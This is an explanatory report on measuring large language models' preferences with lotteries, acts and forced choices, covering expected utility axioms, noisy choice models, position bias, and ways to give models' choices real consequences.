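# Eliciting AI systems' preferences with lotteries and testing whether their rankings are consistent

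## Preferences, lotteries, acts and noisy choices

Preference elicitation means finding out what a chooser prefers by offering it options and recording which ones it takes. Economists and psychologists developed it for people, and researchers now apply it to large language models. Suppose a model chooses explaining a scientific concept (A) over repairing a spreadsheet formula (B), and B over putting eighty words into alphabetical order (C). These choices rank the tasks but don't show how much better A is than B. The model would make the same choices whether B was nearly as good as A or barely better than C.

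A question about a gamble can separate two choosers who give identical answers about sure things. Suppose a model prefers A to B and B to C, and is offered either B for certain or a fair coin flip between A and C. If B is nearly as good as A, the model has little to gain from the flip and a lot to lose. If B is barely better than C, the flip looks attractive.

### Rankings and utility functions

A preference relation is a chooser's ranking of options. The usual notation is x ≽ y, for "x is at least as good as y". If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, the chooser strictly prefers x, written x ≻ y. If both hold, the chooser is indifferent between x and y.

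A preference relation is complete if, for every pair of options x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x or both. Completeness allows indifference but rules out pairs that the chooser neither ranks nor regards as equally good. The relation is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z. A model that picks A over B, B over C, and C over A violates transitivity.

A utility function u gives each option a number, so that u(x) > u(y) exactly when x ≻ y. Every complete and transitive ranking of a finite list of options has many such functions. If A ≻ B ≻ C, for example, the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent the ranking, and so do 100, 99, 1 and 100, 2, 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), these ordinal numbers carry no information beyond the ranking itself. Comparing the step from C to B with the step from B to A requires an interval scale, such as Celsius, on which the step from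 27°C to 29°C equals the step from 41°C to 43°C.

For a while economists did without an interval scale for utility. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should keep to rankings because nobody could accurately measure quantities of pleasure. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, showed how to construct an interval scale from choices between gambles, without measuring pleasure. The axioms of expected utility theory are the conditions under which their method works.

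### Lotteries, states and acts

An outcome is something the chooser might end up with, here A, B or C. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, such as A with probability 0.3, B with 0.2 and C with 0.5. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1.

Uncertainty often comes without known probabilities. For example, a model might not be told the chance of rain in Lisbon tomorrow. Rain and no rain are two states, or ways the world might turn out. An act is an option whose result depends on which state is true, such as "task A if it rains, task C if it stays dry".

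Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann combined the two kinds of uncertainty in 1963 by letting the result of an act in each state be a lottery. *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) retells their example of a horse race followed by a spin of a roulette wheel. People may reasonably disagree about the horses' chances. The winning horse determines which roulette bet the chooser holds, and everyone agrees on the odds of the wheel.

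A mixture of two options yields the first with probability α and the second with probability 1−α. For acts the mixing goes state by state:

(αf + (1−α)g)(s) = αf(s) + (1−α)g(s)

Here f(s) is the lottery that act f gives in state s. With α = ½ and the rain example, it works out like this:

| Act | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| f | A for certain | C for certain |
| g | A 0.5, C 0.5 | B for certain |
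| ½f + ½g | A 0.75, C 0.25 | B 0.5, C 0.5 |

This calculation doesn't use the chance of rain. Mixing changes the known odds within each state but not the unknown odds of the states themselves, so an experimenter can build mixtures without knowing what the chooser believes about the weather.

In this framework, a lottery also counts as an act that gives the same lottery in every state, and a sure outcome as an act that gives the same outcome in every state. The University of Pittsburgh lecture notes *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025) call these constant acts. One preference relation can therefore cover sure outcomes, lotteries with known odds and bets on the weather, so we can test whether a chooser's answers about all three are consistent.

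### What counts as a choice by a language model

Most studies use a forced choice, a question that permits only one of two letters as the answer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described two situations to a model, asked which one it would prefer, and told it to reply with the letter alone. (Their prompt speaks of a "state of the world", but what it describes is an outcome in the sense used here.)

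Behind the letter is a probability. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, roughly words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed rule turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ)

ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that the user or the provider fixes. The system then draws a token at random with these probabilities. Say the letter for task A has a logit one unit above the letter for task B. At temperature 1 the odds are e to 1, so of the answers that name either letter about 73% go to A. At temperature 0.5 the share rises to 88%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero the top token wins every time, and the answers no longer carry any trace of how large the gap was.

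The rule does not restrict the model to the two letters. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models choices between investment portfolios and measured how much probability each put on the permitted letters. Most put nearly all of it there, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter elsewhere. How researchers treat such answers affects their results. Zhou and Ackerman, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), count each unusable reply as half a vote for each option, which makes a refusal look the same as a tie.

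The same question can get different answers mainly because of the random draw, but commercial services vary even at temperature zero, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes this mostly to other users' traffic. The provider processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a very slightly different sum. This can change the answer only when the two letters are almost equally likely to begin with, so it is a minor nuisance for preference studies.

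The probability of choosing A is harder to measure in models that reason in writing before they answer. The formula still holds for each token, but the model samples hundreds of other tokens before it reaches the letter, and the odds of each letter depend on them. The probability of choosing A is therefore an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced. It can't be read off a single set of logits and can only be estimated by asking the question repeatedly. Buchanan and Foster used only models that answer immediately.

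A few repetitions give only a rough estimate of a choice probability. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) reports on all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios. The model answered each pair ten times at temperature 1, and the share of answers in favor of a scenario served as its choice probability. A fair coin flipped ten times lands heads at least seven times about 17% of the time, so a 7–3 split on one pair is weak evidence of a preference. Such data become informative when the model consistently chooses or rejects the same scenario across many pairs.

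### The order of the options

An option's position also affects the answer, sometimes drastically. Buchanan and Foster gave their models pairs of identical portfolios, so a model unaffected by position would split its probability evenly between the two letters. Llama 3.1 8B came fairly close to an even split, but Google's Gemma 4 31B put nearly all of its probability on one letter.

The standard remedy is to ask each question twice, with the options swapped. Suppose being listed first adds 1.5 to an option's logit, while A's real advantage over B is 1. With A first, A leads by 2.5. With B first, B leads by 0.5, so the model will usually pick whichever option comes first. Subtracting the second lead from the first and halving the result recovers A's advantage of 1 exactly. Buchanan and Foster correct the logits in this way. Mazeika and colleagues instead pool the answers from both orders,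 which is the natural choice when the logits are unavailable. Pooling removes the bias towards the first option but makes preferences look weaker than they are. In this example, A gets 65% of the pooled answers, whereas an unbiased model would choose it 73% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking the first option is a learned way of expressing indifference. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both. They also note that pooling the two orders lets a utility function predict the remaining answers much better. A constant bias toward the first option would fit the data equally well without the model expressing indifference, because the bias would change the choice only when the options were close in value. On either explanation, a choice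 that changes when the options swap places is a sign that the two are close in value.

A forced choice hides ties because the model cannot report them. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues more generally that the format's one-letter answers do not distinguish weak preference, indifference and uncertainty. When its experiments allowed neutral answers to questions set in concrete scenarios, many models answered neutrally almost every time.

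### The noisy choice model

If answers vary, a theory of preference has to say how often the better option wins. The noisy choice model used most often is:

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(u(x) − u(y))))

If two options have equal utility, each is chosen with probability one half. As the utility gap grows, the probability of choosing the better option rises towards 1, and k sets how fast. When k = 0 every choice is a coin flip, and when k is very large the better option is almost always chosen. The probability depends only on the product of k and the utility gap, so doubling every utility and halving k leaves it unchanged. A value of k can therefore be interpreted only once the units of utility are fixed.

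When a language model answers with one of two letters, this choice rule is the token rule restricted to those letters, where k(u(x) − u(y)) is the logit gap divided by the temperature. Raising the temperature therefore lowers k without changing the ranking. Buchanan and Foster estimated k at temperature 1 for language models' portfolio choices, on a scale where one unit of utility is one percentage point of expected return. Their estimates range from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B. If one portfolio has a five-point advantage in utility, Llama picks it 55% of the time and Gemma picks it more than 99.9% of the time.

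The formulas match exactly, but this doesn't show that the model has a stable preference, because any set of logits can be read as utilities within a single question. Whether the preference is stable depends on whether the same utilities account for the model's answers across many questions, and Buchanan and Foster state that the architecture does not guarantee this.

Mazeika and colleagues use a Gaussian version, based on the work of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

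Choice frequencies can reveal the gaps between utilities without lotteries, but only if the same k applies to every pair. Let u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.6, u(C) = 0 and k = 5. The model then picks A over B 88% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, and an observer could work backwards from those frequencies to the gaps. But a model may waver because a question is unclearly worded, and the observer would mistake the wavering for a small difference in value. And when the model picks A ten times out of ten, the frequency puts only a rough lower limit on the gap. Lotteries offer a different way to measure the same gaps. If utilities estimated from frequencies also predict which gambles the model takes, they probably reflect more than how steadily it answers.

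### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what a chooser reports when nothing follows from the answer, while a revealed preference is shown by a choice whose result the chooser gets. Mazeika and colleagues collected stated preferences, since the models never received the outcomes they chose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) measured revealed preferences by having twenty models name a task on the first line of the reply and then start work on it. *Mind the Gap* instead calls a choice "revealed" if it is made in a concrete scenario rather than in the abstract, even if the scenario is imaginary. Wang and colleagues rightly object to this usage, because a model deciding what to do in an imaginary scenario is only saying what it would do.

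Even a choice with real results is not the same as a preference, because it also depends on beliefs. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice, without any psychology. In *Preferences*, Guala gives a counterexample in which two diners with different preferences choose the same pizzeria. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers another one but believes it is closed tonight. The rain example has the same structure. A model that chooses "A if it rains, C if it stays dry" over B for certain may value A highly, or may just be confident that it will rain.

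Guala proposes that a preference is a disposition to choose, which depends on beliefs and can have quite different causes in a person and in a committee. This report uses "preference" in that sense for language models. Wang and colleagues use the word in much the same way and take no position on whether models have experiences. A stable tendency to pick A over B is a fact about a model's behaviour and does not show whether the model is conscious.

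## What expected utility theory predicts when lotteries are added to sure choices

Suppose two models, High and Low, both prefer A to B and B to C, and set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 for each. High has u(B) = 0.9 and Low has u(B) = 0.2. They give the same answers about sure outcomes but choose differently between B and a fair coin flip between A and C. The flip has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, so High chooses B and Low chooses the flip.

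The calculation assumes that a chooser values a lottery at the average of its outcomes' utilities. A chooser could instead rank lotteries by their worst outcome, and it would then turn down the flip even if B were only slightly better than C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences over lotteries fit the averaging rule, and Anscombe and Aumann did the same for preferences over acts.

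### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms

Let L, M and N be any lotteries over a fixed list of outcomes. Sarin and Wakker (1997), in *A Single-Stage Approach to Anscombe and Aumann's Expected Utility*, use a modern version of the axioms:

- Order: the preference relation is complete and transitive.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M, and some other mixture of L and N is worse than M. (Both mixtures give L and N probabilities above zero.)
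- Independence: if L ≻ M, then αL + (1−α)N ≻ αM + (1−α)N, for every N and every α strictly between 0 and 1.

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them is small enough to accept. If a model prefers A to B, but would choose B over a lottery between A and deleting a user's files, however small the chance of deletion, its preferences violate continuity.

The usual argument for independence uses a coin that lands heads with probability α. On heads, a chooser that prefers L to M gets whichever of the two it picked, and on tails it gets N either way. Its choice matters only on heads, so it should still pick L. People's choices often violate this axiom. The notation also assumes reduction, because αL + (1−α)N stands for the one-stage lottery with the final probabilities, however many stages the experimenter uses to produce them.

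By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a preference relation satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σₓ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σₓ M(x)u(x)

where L(x) is the probability that L gives to outcome x. The function is unique up to its zero point and its unit. Any other function v that works has the form v(x) = a·u(x) + b, with a > 0. Rescaling of this kind leaves the ratios between utility gaps alone. For Low, the step from B to A is four times the step from C to B, and for High it is one ninth of it, on every permissible scale.

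The proof also shows how to find the utilities. Since B lies between A and C, a gamble that gives A with some probability q, and C otherwise, is exactly as good as B. Continuity guarantees that such a q exists, and independence guarantees that there is only one, because raising the chance of A always improves the gamble. This q is called the probability equivalent of B, and if u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, it is also B's utility. We can value a longer lottery by replacing each outcome with its equivalent gamble and calculating the total chance of A. For example, if a lottery gives A with probability 0.3, B with 0.2 and C with 0.5, High should find it exactly as good as a 48% chance of A with C otherwise, and Low should find it exactly as good as a 34% chance.

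### Anscombe and Aumann's two layers

In 1963, Anscombe and Aumann obtained probabilities for states by using this theorem twice. In Bastianello and Vergopoulos's account of the argument, the chooser satisfies the axioms both for lotteries over outcomes, which yields a utility function u, and for lotteries whose prizes are acts, which yields another utility function, u\*. For example, a lottery over acts might give the model "A if it rains, C if it stays dry" on heads and B for certain on tails.

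Two more assumptions connect the layers. Monotonicity means that improving what an act gives in one state, without changing the other states, never makes the act worse. The other, which Sarin and Wakker call reversal of order, means that "it is immaterial whether the wheel is spun before or after the race", as *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2014) quotes from the original.

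If u\* is 1 for A in every state and 0 for C in every state, the chooser's subjective probability of rain is u\* of the act "A if it rains, C if it stays dry". If a model is indifferent between that act and a lottery with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C, its probability of rain is 0.3. *A Definition of Subjective Probability by Anscombe and Aumann*, a set of notes on the 1963 paper, describes this number as the threshold chance of A above which the chooser prefers the lottery to the act.

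Reversal of order is the main assumption needed to show that these numbers behave like probabilities. It means that the model doesn't care whether a coin is flipped before or after the weather is known. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the model holds the bet "A if it rains, C if it stays dry" or the bet "A if it stays dry, C if it rains". Under reversal of order, this is as good as an even chance of A or C in either weather, which has utility 0.5. By the averaging rule for lotteries over acts, it is also worth half of P(rain) plus half of P(dry). The two probabilities must therefore add to 1, so P(dry) is 0.7 given that P(rain) is 0.3.

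The same trick values any act. Consider the act g that gives an even chance of A or C if it rains and B for certain if it stays dry, and take Low, for whom B is as good as a 20% chance of A. Build a lottery over acts with a 50% chance of the bet on rain, a 20% chance of the bet on dry weather, and a 30% chance of C for certain. If it rains, this lottery gives A with probability 0.5. If it stays dry, it gives A with probability 0.2. In each state it is as good as what g gives there, so it is as good as g overall, and its value is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.29. That sum is the subjective expected utility of g. (For High the corresponding chances are 0.5 and 0.9, which add to more than 1, so the proof mixes g with C first to shrink them.)

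### The textbook version

Most later work uses a simpler version that Peter Fishburn published in 1970. It ranks acts only, without lotteries over acts, and has five axioms:

- Order: the preference relation over acts is complete and transitive.
- Continuity: if f ≻ g ≻ h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other is worse.
- Independence: f ≽ g exactly when αf + (1−α)h ≽ αg + (1−α)h, for every act h and every α above 0 and up to 1.
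- Monotonicity: if f(s) ≽ g(s) in every state s, then f ≽ g.
- Non-triviality: there are acts f and g with f ≻ g.

In the monotonicity axiom, f(s) and g(s) are lotteries, compared by how the chooser ranks the constant acts that give those lotteries in every state. The axiom therefore requires the chooser to rank lotteries the same way whichever state is true. Someone who wants an umbrella only when it rains does not meet this requirement.

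Reversal of order is no longer listed as a separate assumption because the definition of a mixture now includes it. The act ½f + ½g mixes the results of f and g state by state, and the notation has no separate way to write a coin flip that decides beforehand whether the chooser holds f or g. Battigalli and colleagues point out that Fishburn's framework cannot express the difference between randomizing before and after the state is settled. An experimenter can express it by writing two different prompts, so the 1963 version, which lists the assumption separately, is the better guide to what needs testing.

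The five axioms hold if and only if there are probabilities P(s) for the states and a non-constant utility function u such that

f ≽ g exactly when Σₛ P(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σₛ P(s)u(g(s))

Here u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that f gives in state s. The probabilities are unique, and u is unique up to its zero point and unit, as before.

High and Low can agree about the weather and still disagree about acts. Let both put the chance of rain at 0.3. Let f be the bet that gives A if it rains and C if it stays dry, and g the act valued above:

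| Act | Value to High | Value to Low |
|---|---|---|
| f | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| g | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| ½f + ½g | 0.54 | 0.295 |

High prefers g by a wide margin, while Low slightly prefers f. Since their beliefs are the same, the whole difference comes from u(B).

### How the axioms produce probabilities

The proof of the textbook version has three steps. It starts from the fact that acts mix just as lotteries do, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern argument applies to them. Independence and continuity therefore yield a function V that represents the ranking of acts and averages over mixtures:

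V(αf + (1−α)g) = αV(f) + (1−α)V(g)

Let there be n states, and pick any act h as a reference point. Write fₛ for the act that agrees with f in state s and with h in every other state. Then

(1/n)f + ((n−1)/n)h = (1/n)f₁ + … + (1/n)fₙ

because in every state both sides give f's result with probability 1/n and h's result the rest of the time. Applying V to both sides and multiplying by n gives

V(f) = V(f₁) + … + V(fₙ) − (n−1)V(h)

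Each V(fₛ) depends only on what f gives in state s. So V is a sum with one term per state, V(f) = Σₛ Vₛ(f(s)). The terms can still rank outcomes differently in different states, so a chooser could prefer A to C when it rains and C to A when it is dry.

Monotonicity rules that out. Let A be the best outcome and C the worst. Any lottery p is as good as a gamble that gives A with probability u(p) and C otherwise. By monotonicity, putting that gamble in place of p in a single state leaves the act as good as before. Hence

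Vₛ(p) = Vₛ(C) + wₛu(p), where wₛ = Vₛ(A) − Vₛ(C)

Every state's term is now a constant plus a multiple of the same utility function. The coefficient wₛ cannot be negative, because getting A instead of C in one state never makes an act worse.

The constants are the same for all acts, so they drop out of every comparison and leave Σₛ wₛu(f(s)). By non-triviality at least one weight is above zero, so we can divide each weight by their total. The results are non-negative and add to 1, and they are the probabilities P(s). They are unique because the chooser's preferences determine which lottery between A and C is exactly as good as the bet "A if s is true, C otherwise", and P(s) is the chance of A in that lottery. Treating P(s) as the chooser's belief also requires assuming that each outcome is worth the same in every state.

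### What each kind of choice reveals

Choices between sure outcomes reveal only how an agent ranks them. Choices between acts without lotteries reveal somewhat more. With three outcomes and two states there are nine such acts, from "A either way" to "C either way", and 36 pairs of them. Suppose a researcher asks High about all 36. High prefers B for certain (expected utility 0.9) to the bet "A if it stays dry, C if it rains" (0.7), while Low prefers the bet. High's answer shows that u(B) is greater than P(dry), but the researcher doesn't know either number.

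The other 35 answers are also inequalities, and together they are consistent with a wide range of probabilities and utilities. If P(rain) is 0.3, every value of u(B) between 0.7 and 1 produces the same ranking of all nine acts. If u(B) is 0.9, every P(rain) from 0.1 to about 0.47 also produces that ranking. Asking the same questions more often or more carefully wouldn't narrow these ranges, because choosers whose values fall anywhere within them give identical answers.

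More states would help, since each new state allows finer comparisons. The statistician Leonard Savage took this approach in 1954, nine years before Anscombe and Aumann. His acts give a plain outcome in each state, and his assumptions include no probabilities. He assumed instead that the chooser can divide the states into events as unlikely as one likes. Given any g ≻ h and any outcome x, there must be a way to divide the states so finely that g is still preferred to h after x replaces the result in any one part of either g or h.

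Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2014) show how this yields numerical probabilities. The axiom implies that, for every n, the states can be divided into 2ⁿ events that the chooser regards as equally likely. The probability of rain is measured by counting how many of these events can be combined before the chooser would rather bet on them than on rain, then dividing that count by 2ⁿ. For example, ten tosses of a coin that the model considers fair have 1,024 possible sequences. If the model would rather bet on rain than on 307 of them, but would rather bet on 308 of them than on rain, its probability of rain is between 0.2998 and 0.3008. An exact value requires repeating this for every n, which requires infinitely many states.

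Savage's theorem, like Anscombe and Aumann's, gives a unique probability and a utility function on an interval scale, but it requires a much larger set of imaginary options. Savage assumed the chooser can rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Battigalli and colleagues count ten billion of these for ten states and ten outcomes. Many are hard to make sense of. In Savage's own example, a cook must decide whether to break a sixth egg, which may be rotten, into a bowl with five good ones. The possible assignments include one that produces a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is rotten and ruins all the eggs if it is good.

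Anscombe and Aumann get the same information from two states. Comparing B with a series of gambles between A and C gives u(B), and comparing a bet on rain with such gambles gives P(rain). Their framework still includes strange options, because it covers every assignment of lotteries to states. Sarin and Wakker give an example with three horses, four possible prizes and only three bets on sale. Even without the lotteries, the framework adds every assignment of prizes to horses, including bets that win money whichever horse comes first. (They put the total at 81, but four prizes over three horses make 4³ = 64.) Sarin and Wakker's own version needs only six imaginary bets, besides the ordinary lotteries, to reach the same conclusion.

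The researcher's choice of bets especially affects what the answers can reveal about beliefs. Battigalli and colleagues prove that the expected utility formula can hold on a restricted set of options without determining the probabilities. For example, if every option gave the same result in rain and in dry weather, any probability of rain would fit the answers. They also show that the probabilities are unique when the set contains all bets on all events.

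Anscombe and Aumann keep their theory simple by assuming known probabilities from the start. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* classes the theory as intermediate for this reason, and *Discounted Subjective Expected Utility in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that the assumption has drawn wide criticism. The same paper notes that Savage himself used a fair coin to defend one of his postulates, although his formal theory doesn't include one. *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2003) removes the need for known probabilities by defining mixtures of acts from the chooser's preferences alone, and these mixtures obey the same algebra as mixtures made with a roulette wheel. The criticism is serious for anyone asking whether probability can be derived from preference, but for someone questioning a language model, the practical concern is whether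 the model treats "a 30% chance" in a prompt as 30%. If it acts as though the chance were 20%, both the utilities and the beliefs inferred from its choices will be wrong.

### Predictions that a researcher can test

For sure outcomes, the theory predicts only that the ranking is complete and has no cycles. It predicts much more once lotteries and acts are added. With three outcomes and two states, setting u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0 leaves two numbers, u(B) and P(rain), that determine the choice between any two acts. Suppose a researcher has found that u(B) = 0.9 and P(rain) = 0.3 for High. The act "A if it rains, B if it stays dry" is then worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93. High should prefer this act to a 90% chance of A, with C otherwise, but should prefer a 95% chance of A to the act. If it doesn't, the two numbers do not describe its preferences.

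Other predictions hold whatever the numbers are, so a researcher can test them without measuring anything first.

A mixture of two options ranks between them. If f ≻ g, then f ≻ αf + (1−α)g ≻ g for any α strictly between 0 and 1. Both preferences follow from independence. Mixing f into both sides of f ≻ g gives the first, because the left side remains f and the right side becomes a mixture of f and g. Mixing g into both sides gives the second, because the left side becomes a mixture and the right side remains g. In the table above, High and Low rank f and g in opposite orders, but both rank ½f + ½g between them.

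A coin flip between two acts is never strictly better than both of them, because its value is the average of their values, and an average can't exceed the larger number. If the acts are equally good, the flip is exactly as good as either. Battigalli and colleagues make the same point about random choices among any number of options, where a chooser who maximizes subjective expected utility gains nothing by randomizing over simply choosing the best option. Some choosers do strictly prefer the flip when they face ambiguity, which violates the theory.

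Expected utility theory also predicts that a model's preference between two outcomes will keep the same direction when each is mixed with the same third outcome in the same proportion. A model that prefers A to B should prefer a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B when both gambles otherwise give C. The same holds at 50% and 90%, and with any other outcome in place of C. The preference should be weaker between the gambles, however, because mixing shrinks the utility gap. Under the noisy choice model with k = 5, Low picks A over B 98% of the time when both are certain, because the gap is 0.8. Between the 10% chances, the gap is only 0.08, and Low picks the better gamble 60% of the time. A researcher who asked ten times could easily see a 5–5 split and wrongly conclude that the preference had vanished.

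The timing of the coin flip should make no difference either. In one prompt, a coin decides now whether the model holds f or g, and the weather then determines the result. In another, the coin is flipped once the weather is known. Each final result has the same probability in each state, so the model should value the two arrangements equally. *Ambiguity, randomization and the timing of resolution of uncertainty* (2024) confirms that the order doesn't matter under subjective expected utility, but finds that fixing the order in advance rules out plausible patterns of choice by people who dislike ambiguity. Battigalli and colleagues add that the equivalence holds only if the chooser is committed and can't swap f for g after seeing the coin, so a prompt needs to include this condition.

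A model's beliefs about probabilities must also be consistent with each other. Sarin and Wakker propose checking this by measuring the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events, and then separately measuring the probability that one or the other happens. If a model treats a bet on light rain like a 20% chance and a bet on heavy rain like a 10% chance, it should treat a bet on either kind of rain like a 30% chance.

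### Agents that face no uncertainty

One objection is that expected utility theory has very little to do with an agent that knows what will happen. If the world is deterministic and the agent predicts it perfectly, every option it faces is a sure outcome. Continuity and independence then have nothing to apply to, and the only remaining requirement is that the agent rank outcomes without cycles. High and Low would always behave identically in such a world, and calling either of them an expected utility maximizer would mean only that it has a ranking.

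The objection is correct within its limits. The theorems don't restrict which outcomes get high utilities, so they can't be used to deduce what an AI system will want. They also don't imply that an agent consults its utilities before choosing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as whatever makes the calculation of expectations legitimate. An agent that satisfies the axioms already chooses as if it maximized expected utility, and one that violates them has no utility function that represents its choices in this way.

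Researchers can use lotteries to measure an agent's utilities even if the agent never faces uncertainty outside the experiment. Bastianello and Vergopoulos describe Anscombe and Aumann's known probabilities as a yardstick for unknown ones, and known probabilities can measure utilities equally well. If a preference is a disposition to choose, then High and Low have different preferences even in the deterministic world, because they would answer the question about the coin flip differently if someone asked it.

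I think the reply succeeds, but only for a limited sense of "how much". High's 0.9 means it would give up B for a chance of A above 90%, but not below. High might demand such good odds because it values B almost as much as A. Or it might value B much less than A but dislike risk. Both explanations predict the same choices between lotteries, so these choices alone can't show which is right.

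## Giving the system's choices real consequences

Before asking a language model to choose between tasks A and B, a researcher has to decide what will happen once it answers. A false answer leaves the model worse off only if the choice has consequences, such as having to do the task it named when it prefers the other.

Experimental economists almost always tie what subjects earn to what they choose, and their profession does not allow them to deceive subjects about the design (Echenique and Prasad, 2019, *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*). Most researchers who study language models only ask the models what they prefer, without attaching consequences to the answers.

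Researchers could also ask the model to explain its choices, but the explanations are less reliable than the choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had AI models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes such as safety and efficacy. The AI models also named the attribute that had mattered most. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, so the choices followed a pattern. But the AI models named the attribute that best explained their choice only 61% of the time.

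### What can serve as a consequence

Work is the easiest consequence to deliver, since a language model can start on the task it chose in the same reply. A researcher can also donate money to a cause the model picks. The donation is real even if the model owns nothing, though the model usually can't check that anyone paid.

Letting a system end its session also gives its choice a real consequence. Wang and colleagues gave models "free time" in a computing environment with a web browser, a command line and a tool that closed the session. Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often closed it early, but the tools had also confused them, so leaving can be a sign of confusion as well as of a preference for stopping.

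Researchers can't deliver many of the outcomes they ask about. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, offered options that included a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak. No researcher can bring about that fall in poverty, and a chatbot can't keep a kayak, so choices between such outcomes can only be stated preferences.

Even if researchers can deliver a consequence, it affects a model's answer only if the model believes it will happen. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues stopped each reply after 300 tokens to save money, so no model finished the job it had picked. They argue that this didn't affect the choices because a model can't know about the limit when it chooses. That seems right for the models they tested, but future models may learn about the limit from their training data.

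The consequence also has to matter to the chooser. Money works for people because nearly everyone wants more of it. Nobody has identified an equivalent for language models, and researchers can't assume one, because they are trying to find out what the model wants. Requiring the model to do the task ensures that its choice has a consequence, but doesn't guarantee that the model cares which task it gets.

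### Carrying out one answer at random

A preference study may ask hundreds of questions, and carrying out every answer would be expensive and would also change the answers. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, retells the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a hot man who would most like a swim, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Once the man is sure to get the swim, asking him to choose between a shower and a beer no longer reveals how he ranks those two on their own, because he is now choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer.

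The random-question procedure avoids this. The researcher asks all the questions, draws one at random and carries out only the answer to that question. If the answer was a lottery, the researcher runs it. Savage credited the idea to W. Allen Wallis and noted that the economist Maurice Allais had used it too.

Independence makes truthful answers the best plan. Suppose there are n questions, each equally likely to be drawn, and the model's answers are a₁, …, aₙ. What the model holds before the draw is a mixture of its own answers:

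(1/n)a₁ + (1/n)a₂ + … + (1/n)aₙ

Let question 1 offer x or y, and let the model prefer x. Write N for the equal mixture of its other n−1 answers. A truthful answer to question 1 gives the model the first of these mixtures, and a false answer gives it the second:

(1/n)x + ((n−1)/n)N

(1/n)y + ((n−1)/n)N

The truthful answer gives a mixture of x and N, and the false answer gives a mixture of y and the same N in the same proportion. Since x ≻ y, independence implies that the truthful mixture is better. This holds for any N, so the model's answers to other questions don't matter. A model that had planned several false answers could correct them one by one and gain from each correction.

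Each correction raises expected utility by only (u(x) − u(y))/n. For the model Low from the previous section, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.2, so if a choice between them is one of ten questions, the truthful answer adds only 0.08 to the value of the whole set. This equals the earlier gap between a 10% chance of A and a 10% chance of B, so under the noisy choice model Low would often answer falsely if it compared the two complete sets of answers. A long list of questions may therefore produce noisier answers than a short one, even from a chooser that satisfies independence.

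### Holt's objection

People often violate independence, and in 1986 the economist Charles Holt pointed out that such people might do better by answering falsely. Healy works through a case with two questions, each with a 50% chance of being drawn. Let L be a fair coin flip between $0 and $3. Question 1 offers a choice between L and a sure $1, and question 2 offers a choice between L and a sure $2. The subject ranks $2 above L and L above $1, so the truthful answers are L and $2.

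A subject might give probabilities the wrong weight, treating a 25% chance correctly but a 50% chance as if it were 40% and a 75% chance as if it were 55%. To value a lottery, the subject takes each dollar in turn and multiplies it by the weight for the chance of getting at least that much. Economists call this rank-dependent utility. L offers a 50% chance of all three dollars, so it is worth 3 × 0.40 = $1.20 to this subject, which lies between $1 and $2 as required.

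Answering truthfully gives the subject a 25% chance of $0, a 50% chance of $2 and a 25% chance of $3. The chance of getting at least $2 is 75%, so the first two dollars are worth 2 × 0.55 = $1.10. The third is worth $0.25, for a total of $1.35. If the subject falsely picks $1 in question 1, it gets an even chance of $1 or $2. The first dollar is certain and the second is worth $0.40, for a total of $1.40. The subject therefore does better by choosing $1, even though it prefers L.

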